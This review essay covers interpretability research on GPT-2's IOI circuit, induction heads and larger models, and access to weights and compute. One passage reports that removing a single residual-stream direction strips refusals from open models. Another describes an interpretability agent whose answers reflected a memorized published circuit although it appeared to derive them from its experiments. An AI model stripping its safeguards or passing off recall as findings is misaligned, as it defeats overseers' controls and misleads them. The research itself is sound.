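The researchers subtracted the average over the four letters, leaving only the part of each component's contribution that favours one letter over the others. A single run gives this figure for every component, whereas a separate run for each head would take a lot of compute in Chinchilla. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with outputs from a question that had a different answer, Chinchilla mostly switched to that answer.

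Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They resemble the name movers in GPT-2 small. To find out how they choose a letter, the team compressed the queries and keys of one such head to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. The compressed values seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third". A head that used only list position should work equally well when random letters replace A to D, but position explained the head's behaviour only partly in that case.

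The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller total effect when the team replaced their outputs. The team couldn't say why, but it suspected that backup behaviour like GPT-2's was distorting some of the results.

The Chinchilla result is good evidence that the techniques work on a model 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. It is weaker evidence that they lead to understanding, because the team could find the attention heads but only partly explain them. The team also made the problem easier by using six topics on which Chinchilla did well, focusing on the last part of the circuit, and leaving aside how the model determined which answer was correct.

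### Induction heads

Induction heads were among the parts of the IOI circuit that researchers already knew from other models. Their usual job is to continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, if a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in different layers can predict "sat":

1. At the first "sat", a previous token head records that the word before was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position with that record and finds the first "sat".
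3. It copies "sat" to the output, raising its logit.

The same steps work for any two tokens A and B, so researchers usually write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. They test for it with random tokens so that the model can't rely on familiar phrases. A model with one layer can't form an ordinary induction head, because the second head uses information that the first head wrote in an earlier layer.

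The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They asked whether induction heads explain why models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones. Loss, −log of the probability given to the right token, measures how badly a prediction went, so they used this score:

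in-context learning = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

The score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then barely changed. A score of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times higher at position 500 than at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period in models of every size with more than one layer.

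Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so the team also changed the design of some models. Normally an attention head compares its query with a key computed at each earlier position j. In the altered models, the key mixed in the one from the position before:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of s between 0 and 1. A position's key then carried information about the preceding word, so one head could do what had taken two. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper ones developed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also sharply reduced the score.

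The team ran no such removal experiments on its largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it found heads that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One matched words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples that followed the same pattern as the current line. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for much of the in-context learning in large models, but they don't establish how much.

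Outsiders couldn't have run this study because it needed dozens of copies of each model saved during training, as well as models built with altered attention. OpenAI had published only the finished GPT-2 weights, and Anthropic's models were private.

Outside researchers have since looked for these heads in many finished open models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the five strongest in each of several models, including three sizes of GPT-2. Two of the five in GPT-2 small also belong to the IOI circuit. The study also tested how much the five heads helped each model predict a block of random tokens better when the block appeared a second time. Removing them eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of that improvement, depending on the model. The reduction was only 4.7% in the 355M GPT-2 and 3.6% in the 774M, so other heads can produce most of the improvement without them.

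*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reported that three to six induction heads were necessary in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. However, the three largest models scored only 1% to 5% on the induction test before any heads were removed, so removing heads could not lower their scores much. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that causing 80% damage took the removal of 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in three Qwen2.5 models. Induction heads are common, but the number that matter in GPT-2 is a poor guide to the number that matter in another model.

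### Three figures for GPT-2's success

Published figures for GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task, a useful baseline for comparing circuits, vary widely. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 99.3%, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reported about 80%, and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reported 13%. The papers used different sentences and definitions of success, and the 13% figure probably describes a different model.

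| Source | Sentences | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 100,000 from 15 templates | The right name ranks above the wrong one | 99.3% |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 from 4 templates | The first word the model writes is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 | The right name is the single most likely next token | 13% |
| Xu | The same 500 | The right name ranks above the wrong one | 57% |

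The easiest standard is ranking the correct name above the wrong one, which GPT-2 small can do even when "the" is the most likely next word. In an informal check of about nine million sentences, covering every combination of names, places and objects in one group of templates, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 1.3% of sentences. It had particular trouble when Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient. The 355M and 774M models ranked the wrong name higher in less than 0.1% of sentences.

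Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as a success only if GPT-2 wrote the name. Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys", where GPT-2 failed on 42 of 45 prompts. It failed on 19 of the 255 prompts about other objects. A continuation such as "the" counted as a failure, so these results don't show that GPT-2 chose the wrong person.

The researchers nearly concluded, wrongly, that GPT-2 failed on some prompts because it confused two meanings of "keys". They had used a sparse autoencoder, an add-on network that splits the residual stream into many separate features, and found that a feature for cryptographic keys was strongly active on the failed prompts. If that feature were the cause, removing it should have raised accuracy on those prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated new sets of prompts, GPT-2 still had trouble with "the keys", but the feature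 most associated with failure usually changed.

Neither the prompts nor the scoring rule easily explains Xu's figures. Xu's model got 57%, barely better than chance, on the same ranking test for which *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 99.3%. Xu's earlier paper lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with nanoGPT software on FineWeb, a newer collection of web text. If the later paper used the same model, as seems likely, the 13% comes from a network with GPT-2's design but not OpenAI's weights. Xu's conclusion that GPT-2 small cannot do IOI would then not apply to the model the Redwood team studied.

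### Altered sentences

The Redwood team had found that repeating both names makes GPT-2 small less accurate but doesn't make it fail completely. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit by itself on such sentences. In one version, they added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names appeared twice. In another, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appeared three times and John twice.

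The Redwood team's three-step algorithm excludes any repeated name, so taken literally it should fail on both. The table shows the average logit difference in favour of the correct name for the whole model and for the 26-head circuit with everything else switched off.

| Sentences | Whole model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
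| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's performance fell as the name appeared more often, but the circuit's stayed high. A circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does, so it fails as an explanation when it outperforms the model.

Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the way researchers test circuits. Switching off everything outside the circuit also cuts the routes from most words to the duplicate token heads, which detect repetition, leaving only the route from the second "John". These heads therefore detect John as the repeated name even when the sentence repeats other words, and the circuit excludes him. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". The original sentences couldn't show this difference because they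 repeat only one name.

When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found the same heads as in the original circuit. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original when Mary appeared twice and 85% when she appeared three times. So the list of heads applies to the altered sentences better than the three-step algorithm meant to describe them.

### IOI across random seeds

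The names of the heads are less stable across models. Stanford researchers trained five models with GPT-2 small's design that differ only in random seed, the random choices made during training. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these five with OpenAI's original. By the easy ranking standard, each of the six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI sentences right.

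The researchers wanted to find the smallest group of heads that carries the answer. They used pairs of sentences that name the same two people but differ in which name is repeated, so the right answers differ too:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the outputs of its heads at the last word.
2. Run the first sentence again, but give a chosen set of heads S their outputs from the second.
3. Count a success if the model now prefers the second sentence's answer.

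If μ(S) is the share of pairs on which this works, then:

circuit size = the number of heads in the smallest S with μ(S) > 0.9

They tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each model. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the Stanford models needed two. A search over all 144 heads confirmed that no pair was enough in OpenAI's model and that exactly one pair was enough in each Stanford model. These counts are much smaller than 26 because the test identifies only the heads that output the answer at the end, not those that compute it.

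The difference between needing two heads and needing three could be small in practice, since a set counts if it works on 91% of pairs but not if it works on 89%. He and colleagues found larger differences among ten training runs of Pythia-160M, a model from EleutherAI's research suite that is about the size of GPT-2 small. All ten were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs, while the smallest set they found in the last run had five. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run and on only 23.6% in another.

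The circuit also changed during training without much effect on performance. In the most closely followed run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of pairs on which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A detailed description of the circuit in one finished model may therefore not fit a slightly later copy of the same model.

### IOI in larger models

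Xu studied three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with different designs and training data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total, and it sends each token through only some of its parts. Xu used attention patterns to identify heads resembling four of the classes in GPT-2 small, then removed each group. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

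| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| *Accuracy before removal* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |

Each model depended most on a different class of attention head. Previous token heads play a minor part in GPT-2 small but were essential in Pythia, where removing the apparent name movers helped slightly. To check that the results weren't just general damage from removing heads, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, ten times for each comparison. Removing the name movers clearly hurt OLMoE more than removing random heads (−18 points against −0.5). The difference was less certain in OLMo (−17 against −9.6, with a standard deviation of 8.8).

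The table overstates the contrast in one place. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly affected how often the right name came first, but it cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads help OLMoE separate the two names, as they do in GPT-2 small. Another problem is that Xu identified the classes mainly by where heads attend, while the Redwood team also traced what each group passed on to the next.

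Xu tested only one training run of each model. The ten Pythia-160M runs suggest that some of the differences between models could come from the random seed rather than the models' design. Xu's results show that a researcher can't assume another model uses GPT-2's circuit, but they don't show why the circuits differ.

*Architecture, Not Scale* compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, where groups of heads share keys and values to save memory. On IOI, the three Pythia models lost 80% of their logit difference after two to five removals, and the three Qwen2.5 models after just one. Size made little difference within either family. If grouped-query attention is responsible, some large modern models could be easier to analyse than older small ones.

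There are reasons for doubt, however:

- Removing one shared set of values disables every head that uses it, which in these Qwen2.5 models means six or seven heads. The comparison therefore counts a group in one family against a single head in the other.
- In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads were in the first layer, but the control removed a random head from a middle layer. Xu found on another task that removing any five heads from OLMo's first layer did great damage, so a fair control would have used the same layer.
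- Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and tokenizers, as the paper acknowledges.

He and colleagues' results on larger models also suggest that circuits don't always grow with model size. They studied seven instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. In one family, recalling a country's capital took two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three were at least 99.9% accurate.

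### Dropout and the backup heads

GPT-2 small's circuits might also be unusual because it was trained with dropout, which the Redwood team suspected of causing its backup name movers. If so, later models trained without dropout might have fewer backups, and removing a part would be a more reliable test of what it does. But GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI trained without dropout, also showed backup behaviour, though it was weaker. This suggests that dropout may increase the effect but isn't necessary for it.

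Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offered a different explanation. They argued that a backup doesn't switch on when another part fails. It has been pushing against that part all along, and removing the part also removes the reason for the push. To test this, they weakened the signal from an important component gradually instead of deleting it. They described the contribution E of a later component as:

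E(λ) = a + γλ

λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when nothing in it distinguishes the two possible answers, and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. The constant a is the part of E that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the later component is a "counterweight", which opposes the signal, but less so as the signal fades. A component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump.

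On a task of judging statements true or false, straight lines fitted well for 68 of the 81 components tested in models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. Of these, 52 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

This makes it less likely that backup behaviour is peculiar to GPT-2. It also supports one of the Redwood team's more general lessons, that deleting a part can mislead people about its importance. The explanation is still incomplete because three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit it and the components in the four larger models were ones whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood.

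### A circuit that models know by heart

Neel Nanda had wanted a set of solved circuits so that researchers could check new methods against known answers. The fame of the IOI circuit has made it less reliable for this purpose. By 2026, some of the new methods were AI agents that design and run interpretability experiments themselves. The language models behind them had been trained on text that describes the circuit, so an agent could give the right answer without finding it through its experiments.

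Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an interpretability agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it a list of the parts in each of six known circuits and asked it to work out what each part does, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. Four of the circuits came from GPT-2, three from the small version and one from the 355M version. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with published ones. The agent's explanations often agreed with those of human experts.

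The researchers then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything. It gave the main classes of head, their layer and head numbers, and their roles. It made some mistakes, such as listing five duplicate token heads instead of three, but correctly named all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

This was easy to miss because Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, which might have made them look like honest work. For a less famous circuit, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

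To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of it:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little while α was 0.7 or less, but fell substantially above that. Noise wouldn't have affected accuracy if Claude had only been reciting from memory, so Claude did rely on the evidence. The flat part of the curve could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret the evidence despite moderate noise.

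GPT-2's circuits are still useful for checking methods such as Goodfire's transcoders, which don't involve a language model trained on the literature. For AI agents, Haklay and colleagues suggested a test that needs no published answer. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's output changed, on the assumption that heads with the same function are interchangeable. They scored a grouping of heads by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On IOI, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's averaged 0.03. But an agent that recited the experts' grouping from memory would also score 0.21, so a fair test still needs unpublished circuits.

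## What held outside researchers back: weights, data or computing power

The circuit for a task can differ between models, so researchers who want to know how a larger model works have to examine that model itself. Between 2020 and 2022, outside researchers who tried could lack the model's weights, its training data and checkpoints, or enough computing power to experiment on it. A company can address a lack of weights by publishing them or giving researchers controlled access. A lack of data calls for public datasets and saved checkpoints, and a lack of computing power calls for money or shared machines.

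Lack of access to weights was the main obstacle to studying large models until EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience released theirs in 2021 and 2022. After that, the expense and difficulty of running a large model probably mattered more. Throughout the period, missing training data and checkpoints kept researchers from studying how a model came to behave as it does.

### GPT-3 as a research tool

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users in June 2020 through an API (application programming interface), which let their programs send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its replies. Researchers had to apply at first, but OpenAI had dropped that requirement for research use by November 2021. Shevlane counted 152 supported countries in March 2022, excluding China and Russia. OpenAI also gave some academics free use, and one of its staff told Shevlane that more than 15 universities had joined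 within four months of the launch.

The table compares what an outsider could do with GPT-3 by early 2022 and with a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

| Experiment | GPT-3 through the API | GPT-2 as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Write prompts and measure the answers | Yes, within a quota | Yes |
| Fine-tune on new data | Yes, on OpenAI's computers | Yes |
| Read activations (the model's internal values) | No | Yes |
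| Ablation and activation patching | No | Yes |
| Change chosen weights, as ROME does | No | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | No |
| Compare copies from different points in training | No | No |

Outsiders did a good deal of research through prompting alone. They measured how well GPT-3 solved school mathematics problems, showed that it linked Muslims with violence and other stereotypes, and compared models' false answers in TruthfulQA. One group argued that GPT-3 needed more help than its scores with a few examples suggested, because people had first tried out different prompts. Users also found abilities that OpenAI had missed. Its researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, but outsiders got much better code from it with better prompts.

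Quotas limited this work. One academic group with free access became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and the company had to talk to the group about the cost. Another researcher described a student who had to ration her experiments on the largest model until the monthly allowance reset. The quotas also protected OpenAI, since someone with unlimited access could train a copy of GPT-3 on its outputs.

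Connor Leahy gave Shevlane an example of an experiment the GPT-3 API ruled out. At EleutherAI, he and others trained small classifiers to detect properties such as rudeness from the activations of one layer at a time. The classifiers improved with each deeper layer until the last one, where their performance collapsed. The API returned only the model's output, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the same was true of GPT-3.

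More prompting can't always make up for the missing access. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with internal loops and one without, that respond to every input in exactly the same way when someone reads the output after a fixed delay. They put a lower limit on what it costs to establish a claim about how a network works:

average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D is the information each trial provides for distinguishing the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If researchers can see only inputs and outputs, D is zero for this pair of networks, so no number of trials is enough. If they can also record one internal unit, they reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

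He and colleagues designed the pair to make this point, and many questions about a real language model can be investigated through its answers. Their other example, which is closer to alignment, used five open models that usually refused harmful requests. They removed a single direction, or one particular combination of numbers, from each model's residual stream. Refusal rates, which had ranged from 65% to 91%, fell to at most 1.4%. Counting refusals through an API would not have shown that they depended on a single direction that was so easy to remove.

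One of Shevlane's interviewees thought the API's limits mattered less in practice, because people doing low-level interpretability still had so much to explain in small models. This fairly describes work such as the Mary and John circuit, but researchers couldn't use GPT-2 to study abilities it lacked, such as adding two-digit numbers without special training.

### The case for structured access

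People can both study and use a downloaded model, and a developer can't allow one without the other. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, considered this the basic difficulty with managing risk by choosing what to publish. People need to know enough about a model to run it, and that is also enough to use it for harm. One of his examples was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that generates text, but users could find substitute code online.

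By this reasoning, the staged release of GPT-2 was only selective disclosure, since OpenAI could not control any version after publishing it. Structured access keeps the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can decide who uses it and for what, watch for violations and change the rules later. Shevlane's main early example was GPT-3's API.

He did not want this to end outside research on a model's internals, and suggested two arrangements:

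- A researcher sends the developer a program that performs the analysis, and the developer runs it and sends back the results.
- The developer gives approved researchers deeper access, and they agree not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

He left open how much detail a developer could safely allow, such as whether researchers could study single neurons or only whole layers. He also proposed a central hub to host models for university labs and others who couldn't afford to run such a service themselves.

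Submitting programs to a developer would suit a fixed test better than exploratory work. The Redwood team chose each step of its path patching based on the previous one, and having a developer approve every program would have slowed that process considerably.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms and require companies to allow a minimum of outside interpretability testing. He also questioned whether open release spreads power, because it lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. He argued that organisations that already have money, data and legal authority may gain the most. For example, a worker can't use an AI surveillance system to monitor their boss.

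These replies deal with who makes the rules, but researchers also need lasting access. Shevlane counted the power to withdraw a model as an advantage, because nobody can recall a published file that turns out to be dangerous. But once a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it. In June 2026 Anthropic abruptly disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export control order, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). An independent body overseeing access might not have prevented this, since the order came from a government. The GPT-2 weights downloaded in 2019 still work, so researchers in 2026 could test the Redwood team's circuit on the same model.

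OpenAI had its own reason to let academics keep using the API. Shevlane notes that shutting them out would have increased the pressure to build an open copy of GPT-3, which anyone could have used without following OpenAI's rules. Partial access didn't remove that pressure. BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, complained that models such as GPT-3 came without their training data or checkpoints, "which makes it impossible to answer many important research questions". Shevlane thought the API served researchers better than this complaint suggests but agreed that it could go further.

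### Missing data and missing checkpoints

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but not the WebText documents it was trained on. Outside researchers therefore couldn't establish whether GPT-2 had composed a passage or copied it, and Carlini and colleagues had to ask OpenAI. They also couldn't be sure that GPT-2 had solved a test question without having seen the answer in training. They could partly investigate the origin of a bias. For example, they could use the 250,000 test documents that OpenAI published to estimate how often "she" follows "nurse" in such text and check whether GPT-2 exaggerated the pattern, but they couldn't identify which training documents it had learned the pattern from.

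Without checkpoints from during training, outside researchers couldn't study when OpenAI's GPT-2 learned different things or in what order. DeepMind could do this for its chess program AlphaZero because it had the full training history, and it found that the program learned the value of the pieces first and then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst. GPT-2 also had only one training run for each size, so a researcher who found an odd attention head in GPT-2 small couldn't tell whether it came from the model's design or from chance.

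OpenWebText, the substitute dataset from Brown University, let researchers train new models on similar text that anyone could search. In August 2021 a team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) used it for a project called Mistral, unrelated to the French AI company. The team trained five models of GPT-2's 124M size and five of its 355M size, each from a different random seed, for 400,000 steps, and saved 610 checkpoints from each run. The team wanted to study how training works, whereas earlier replications had aimed to produce a usable model.

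The 6,100 checkpoints took up 22 terabytes, which was too expensive to host without download limits, so the first release included only a small part of them. The team offered to provide the rest to anyone who asked.

Training was harder than the team had expected, and the reason shows what outsiders lose when companies publish results without the details behind them. To save memory and time, the team did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which can't go above about 65,500. In some runs, the product of an attention head's query q and key k grew too large for that format and the training crashed. Adjusting the usual settings didn't help. The team eventually found one remedy in a library that GPT-Neo's code relied on, where it was switched on by default, and another in Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The first was to do this multiplication with 32-bit numbers. The second changed the score itself:

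usual score = q · k / √d

Stanford's score = q · k / (√d × layer number)

where d is the length of the query. The team noted that the GPT-3 paper didn't mention what numerical precision OpenAI had used.

This change matters for anyone who treats the Stanford models as extra copies of GPT-2. The five small Stanford models needed one fewer attention head than OpenAI's to carry the answer to the Mary and John task. The cause could be chance, the different training text and settings, or the altered attention score. The Stanford team also warned that many of its finished runs might have "structural flaws", because a measure of numerical stability was noticeably lower in some than in others. The five models are better evidence of how much the random seed matters within one recipe than of what a second run of OpenAI's recipe would have produced.

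Later projects have gone further with other models. van der Wal (2025) and six colleagues released PolyPythias, 45 new training runs of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and about 7,000 checkpoints. The ten Pythia-160M runs with such different circuits came from this work and the original release. Outsiders now have ample material for studying how small language models learn in general. They still cannot answer questions about the training history of OpenAI's own GPT-2, however much computing power they have.

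### How much memory a model needs

At the usual two bytes per parameter:

gigabytes for the weights = 2 × parameters in billions

Around the start of 2023, when most graphics cards had at most 16 gigabytes of memory, Neel Nanda noted that more expensive ones had up to 40 and the very best had 80.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Smallest hardware that would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
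| GPT-2, largest version | 1.5B | 3 GB | A free Colab notebook |
| GPT-J | 6B | 12 GB | One 16 GB card |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20B | 40 GB | One 80 GB card, since the weights alone fill a 40 GB card |
| GPT-3 or OPT-175B | 175B | 350 GB | Five 80 GB cards |

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, few academics would have had the computing power to load them. This is the best reason to doubt that lack of access to weights was the only serious obstacle.

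Interpretability researchers need memory for the values they save as the model runs, as well as for the weights. For one text of 1,024 tokens, the residual stream of the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers per token after each of 48 layers. That comes to about 0.16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a hundred texts would fill a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

Running time grows even faster than memory as models get larger. Path patching needs a separate run for every attention head, and the computing needed for each run rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest GPT-2 has 8.3 times as many heads as the smallest and 12.6 times as many parameters, so testing every head would take about 100 times as much computing. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 36 times as many heads as the smallest GPT-2 and over 560 times as many parameters, so it would take about 20,000 times as much.

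Neither access to the weights nor memory ruled out the 1.5B version, so computing time may have been one reason the Redwood team used the 124M version. Another was probably the work of interpreting the larger model's many additional attention heads.

When a model doesn't fit on one card, the researcher also needs software that splits it across several, and the code for reading or changing internal values has to work with the split model. Anthropic's staff had Garcon for the company's own models, but TransformerLens, Nanda's public alternative, still couldn't split a model across cards around the start of 2023. So even a well-funded outsider with BLOOM's weights and enough hardware would have had to write much of the software first.

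### The survey behind NNsight and NDIF

If weights had been the main limit, researchers should have moved to stronger models soon after those models' weights became available to download. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, checked this with 184 papers from an existing survey of interpretability research. They recorded the largest open-weight model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

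Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no open model scoring 40% or more, although much better ones were available. Only a small group used models scoring 70% or above. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that a lack of capable models couldn't fully explain the gap and that engineering and infrastructure might also contribute. They estimated that a laboratory with top-end cards could handle models of up to about 70 billion parameters, or 140 gigabytes of weights. A 530-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte, spread over several machines.

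The survey shows that researchers lagged behind the available models, but it is weaker evidence of why. Some wanted a small model. Nanda advised people to begin with the smallest one that could do a task, and a team testing a new method on GPT-2's known circuits would gain little from a model with a high MMLU score. Work on a paper that appeared in spring 2023 might also have begun before the better models came out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated missing scores from similar models, and their sample came from one review of the field, so it may not represent interpretability as a whole. They were also presenting a remedy for the engineering problem, which gave them some reason to emphasise it.

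Their remedy has two parts. NNsight is free software that records an experiment as a list of steps to insert into a model's computation, without running the model on the researcher's own computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared machines and carries out the steps. An experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names a place in the model and says what to read or change there.
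2. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model and performs the operations at the right points, alongside other people's experiments on the same copy.
4. The researcher gets back only the values marked for saving.

In one demonstration, the researchers set three neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 10, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The same few lines of code work on the 405-billion-parameter version, whose weights would take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

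NDIF is affordable because many people share one loaded copy of a model. Its approach also resembles Shevlane's idea of sending an analysis to wherever the model is. NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, so it eases the shortage of computing power but not of weights. A company could offer a similar service for a private model, but it would have to decide which of the model's internal values outsiders could take away.

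### Open weights since 2025

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. They were its first open language models since GPT-2 (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that it trained partly with reinforcement learning, using techniques informed by o3. Outside researchers could therefore examine the internals of a kind of model that they could learn little about from GPT-2, and Højmark and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in their study of reward-seeking.

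The larger GPT-oss model needed modest hardware for its size. Its 117 billion parameters would take up 234 gigabytes at two bytes each, but it runs on one 80-gigabyte card, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. To fit, the weights have to average less than 5.5 bits each, about a third of the usual 16. A 2026 study by He and colleagues used similar compression for its largest model, which has 7.6 billion parameters. Compression reduces the hardware needed to study a model, but it slightly changes the numbers the researcher wants to explain.

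Open models are now much closer to the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

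The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will fall further behind each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so outsiders could be further behind the laboratories' in-house models. Even so, weights are much less scarce than they were after GPT-3, when outsiders waited over two years for a freely downloadable model of the same size.

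The shortage of data has eased less. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none described its training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, but it mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. For most leading open models, outsiders still can't check whether a surprising answer was in the training text.

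Computing power has become a bigger problem for work on the largest open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 6,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 75 80-gigabyte GPUs. Compressing them to four bits each would still leave 1,500 gigabytes, which needs 19 GPUs. In 2019, anyone who could download OpenAI's best open model could also afford to run it, which isn't true of the best open model now.

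Evidence from recent papers suggests that access to weights still affects what researchers can learn. *Modelpedia* (2026) used language models to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, and sorted them by type of evidence. A finding counted as interventional if researchers had changed something inside a model and seen the output change, and as correlational if they had only measured and compared. Most of the observational and interventional findings came from open models. The many findings about closed models such as the later GPTs were mostly correlational.

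But correlational evidence was also common for open models, so researchers often didn't intervene even when they could. The count has weaknesses, since the project examined only the 15% of papers that a simple scoring system ranked as most relevant, and mainly used another language model to check the extracted findings. It also doesn't show whether researchers lacked the machines for an intervention or had a question that didn't need one.
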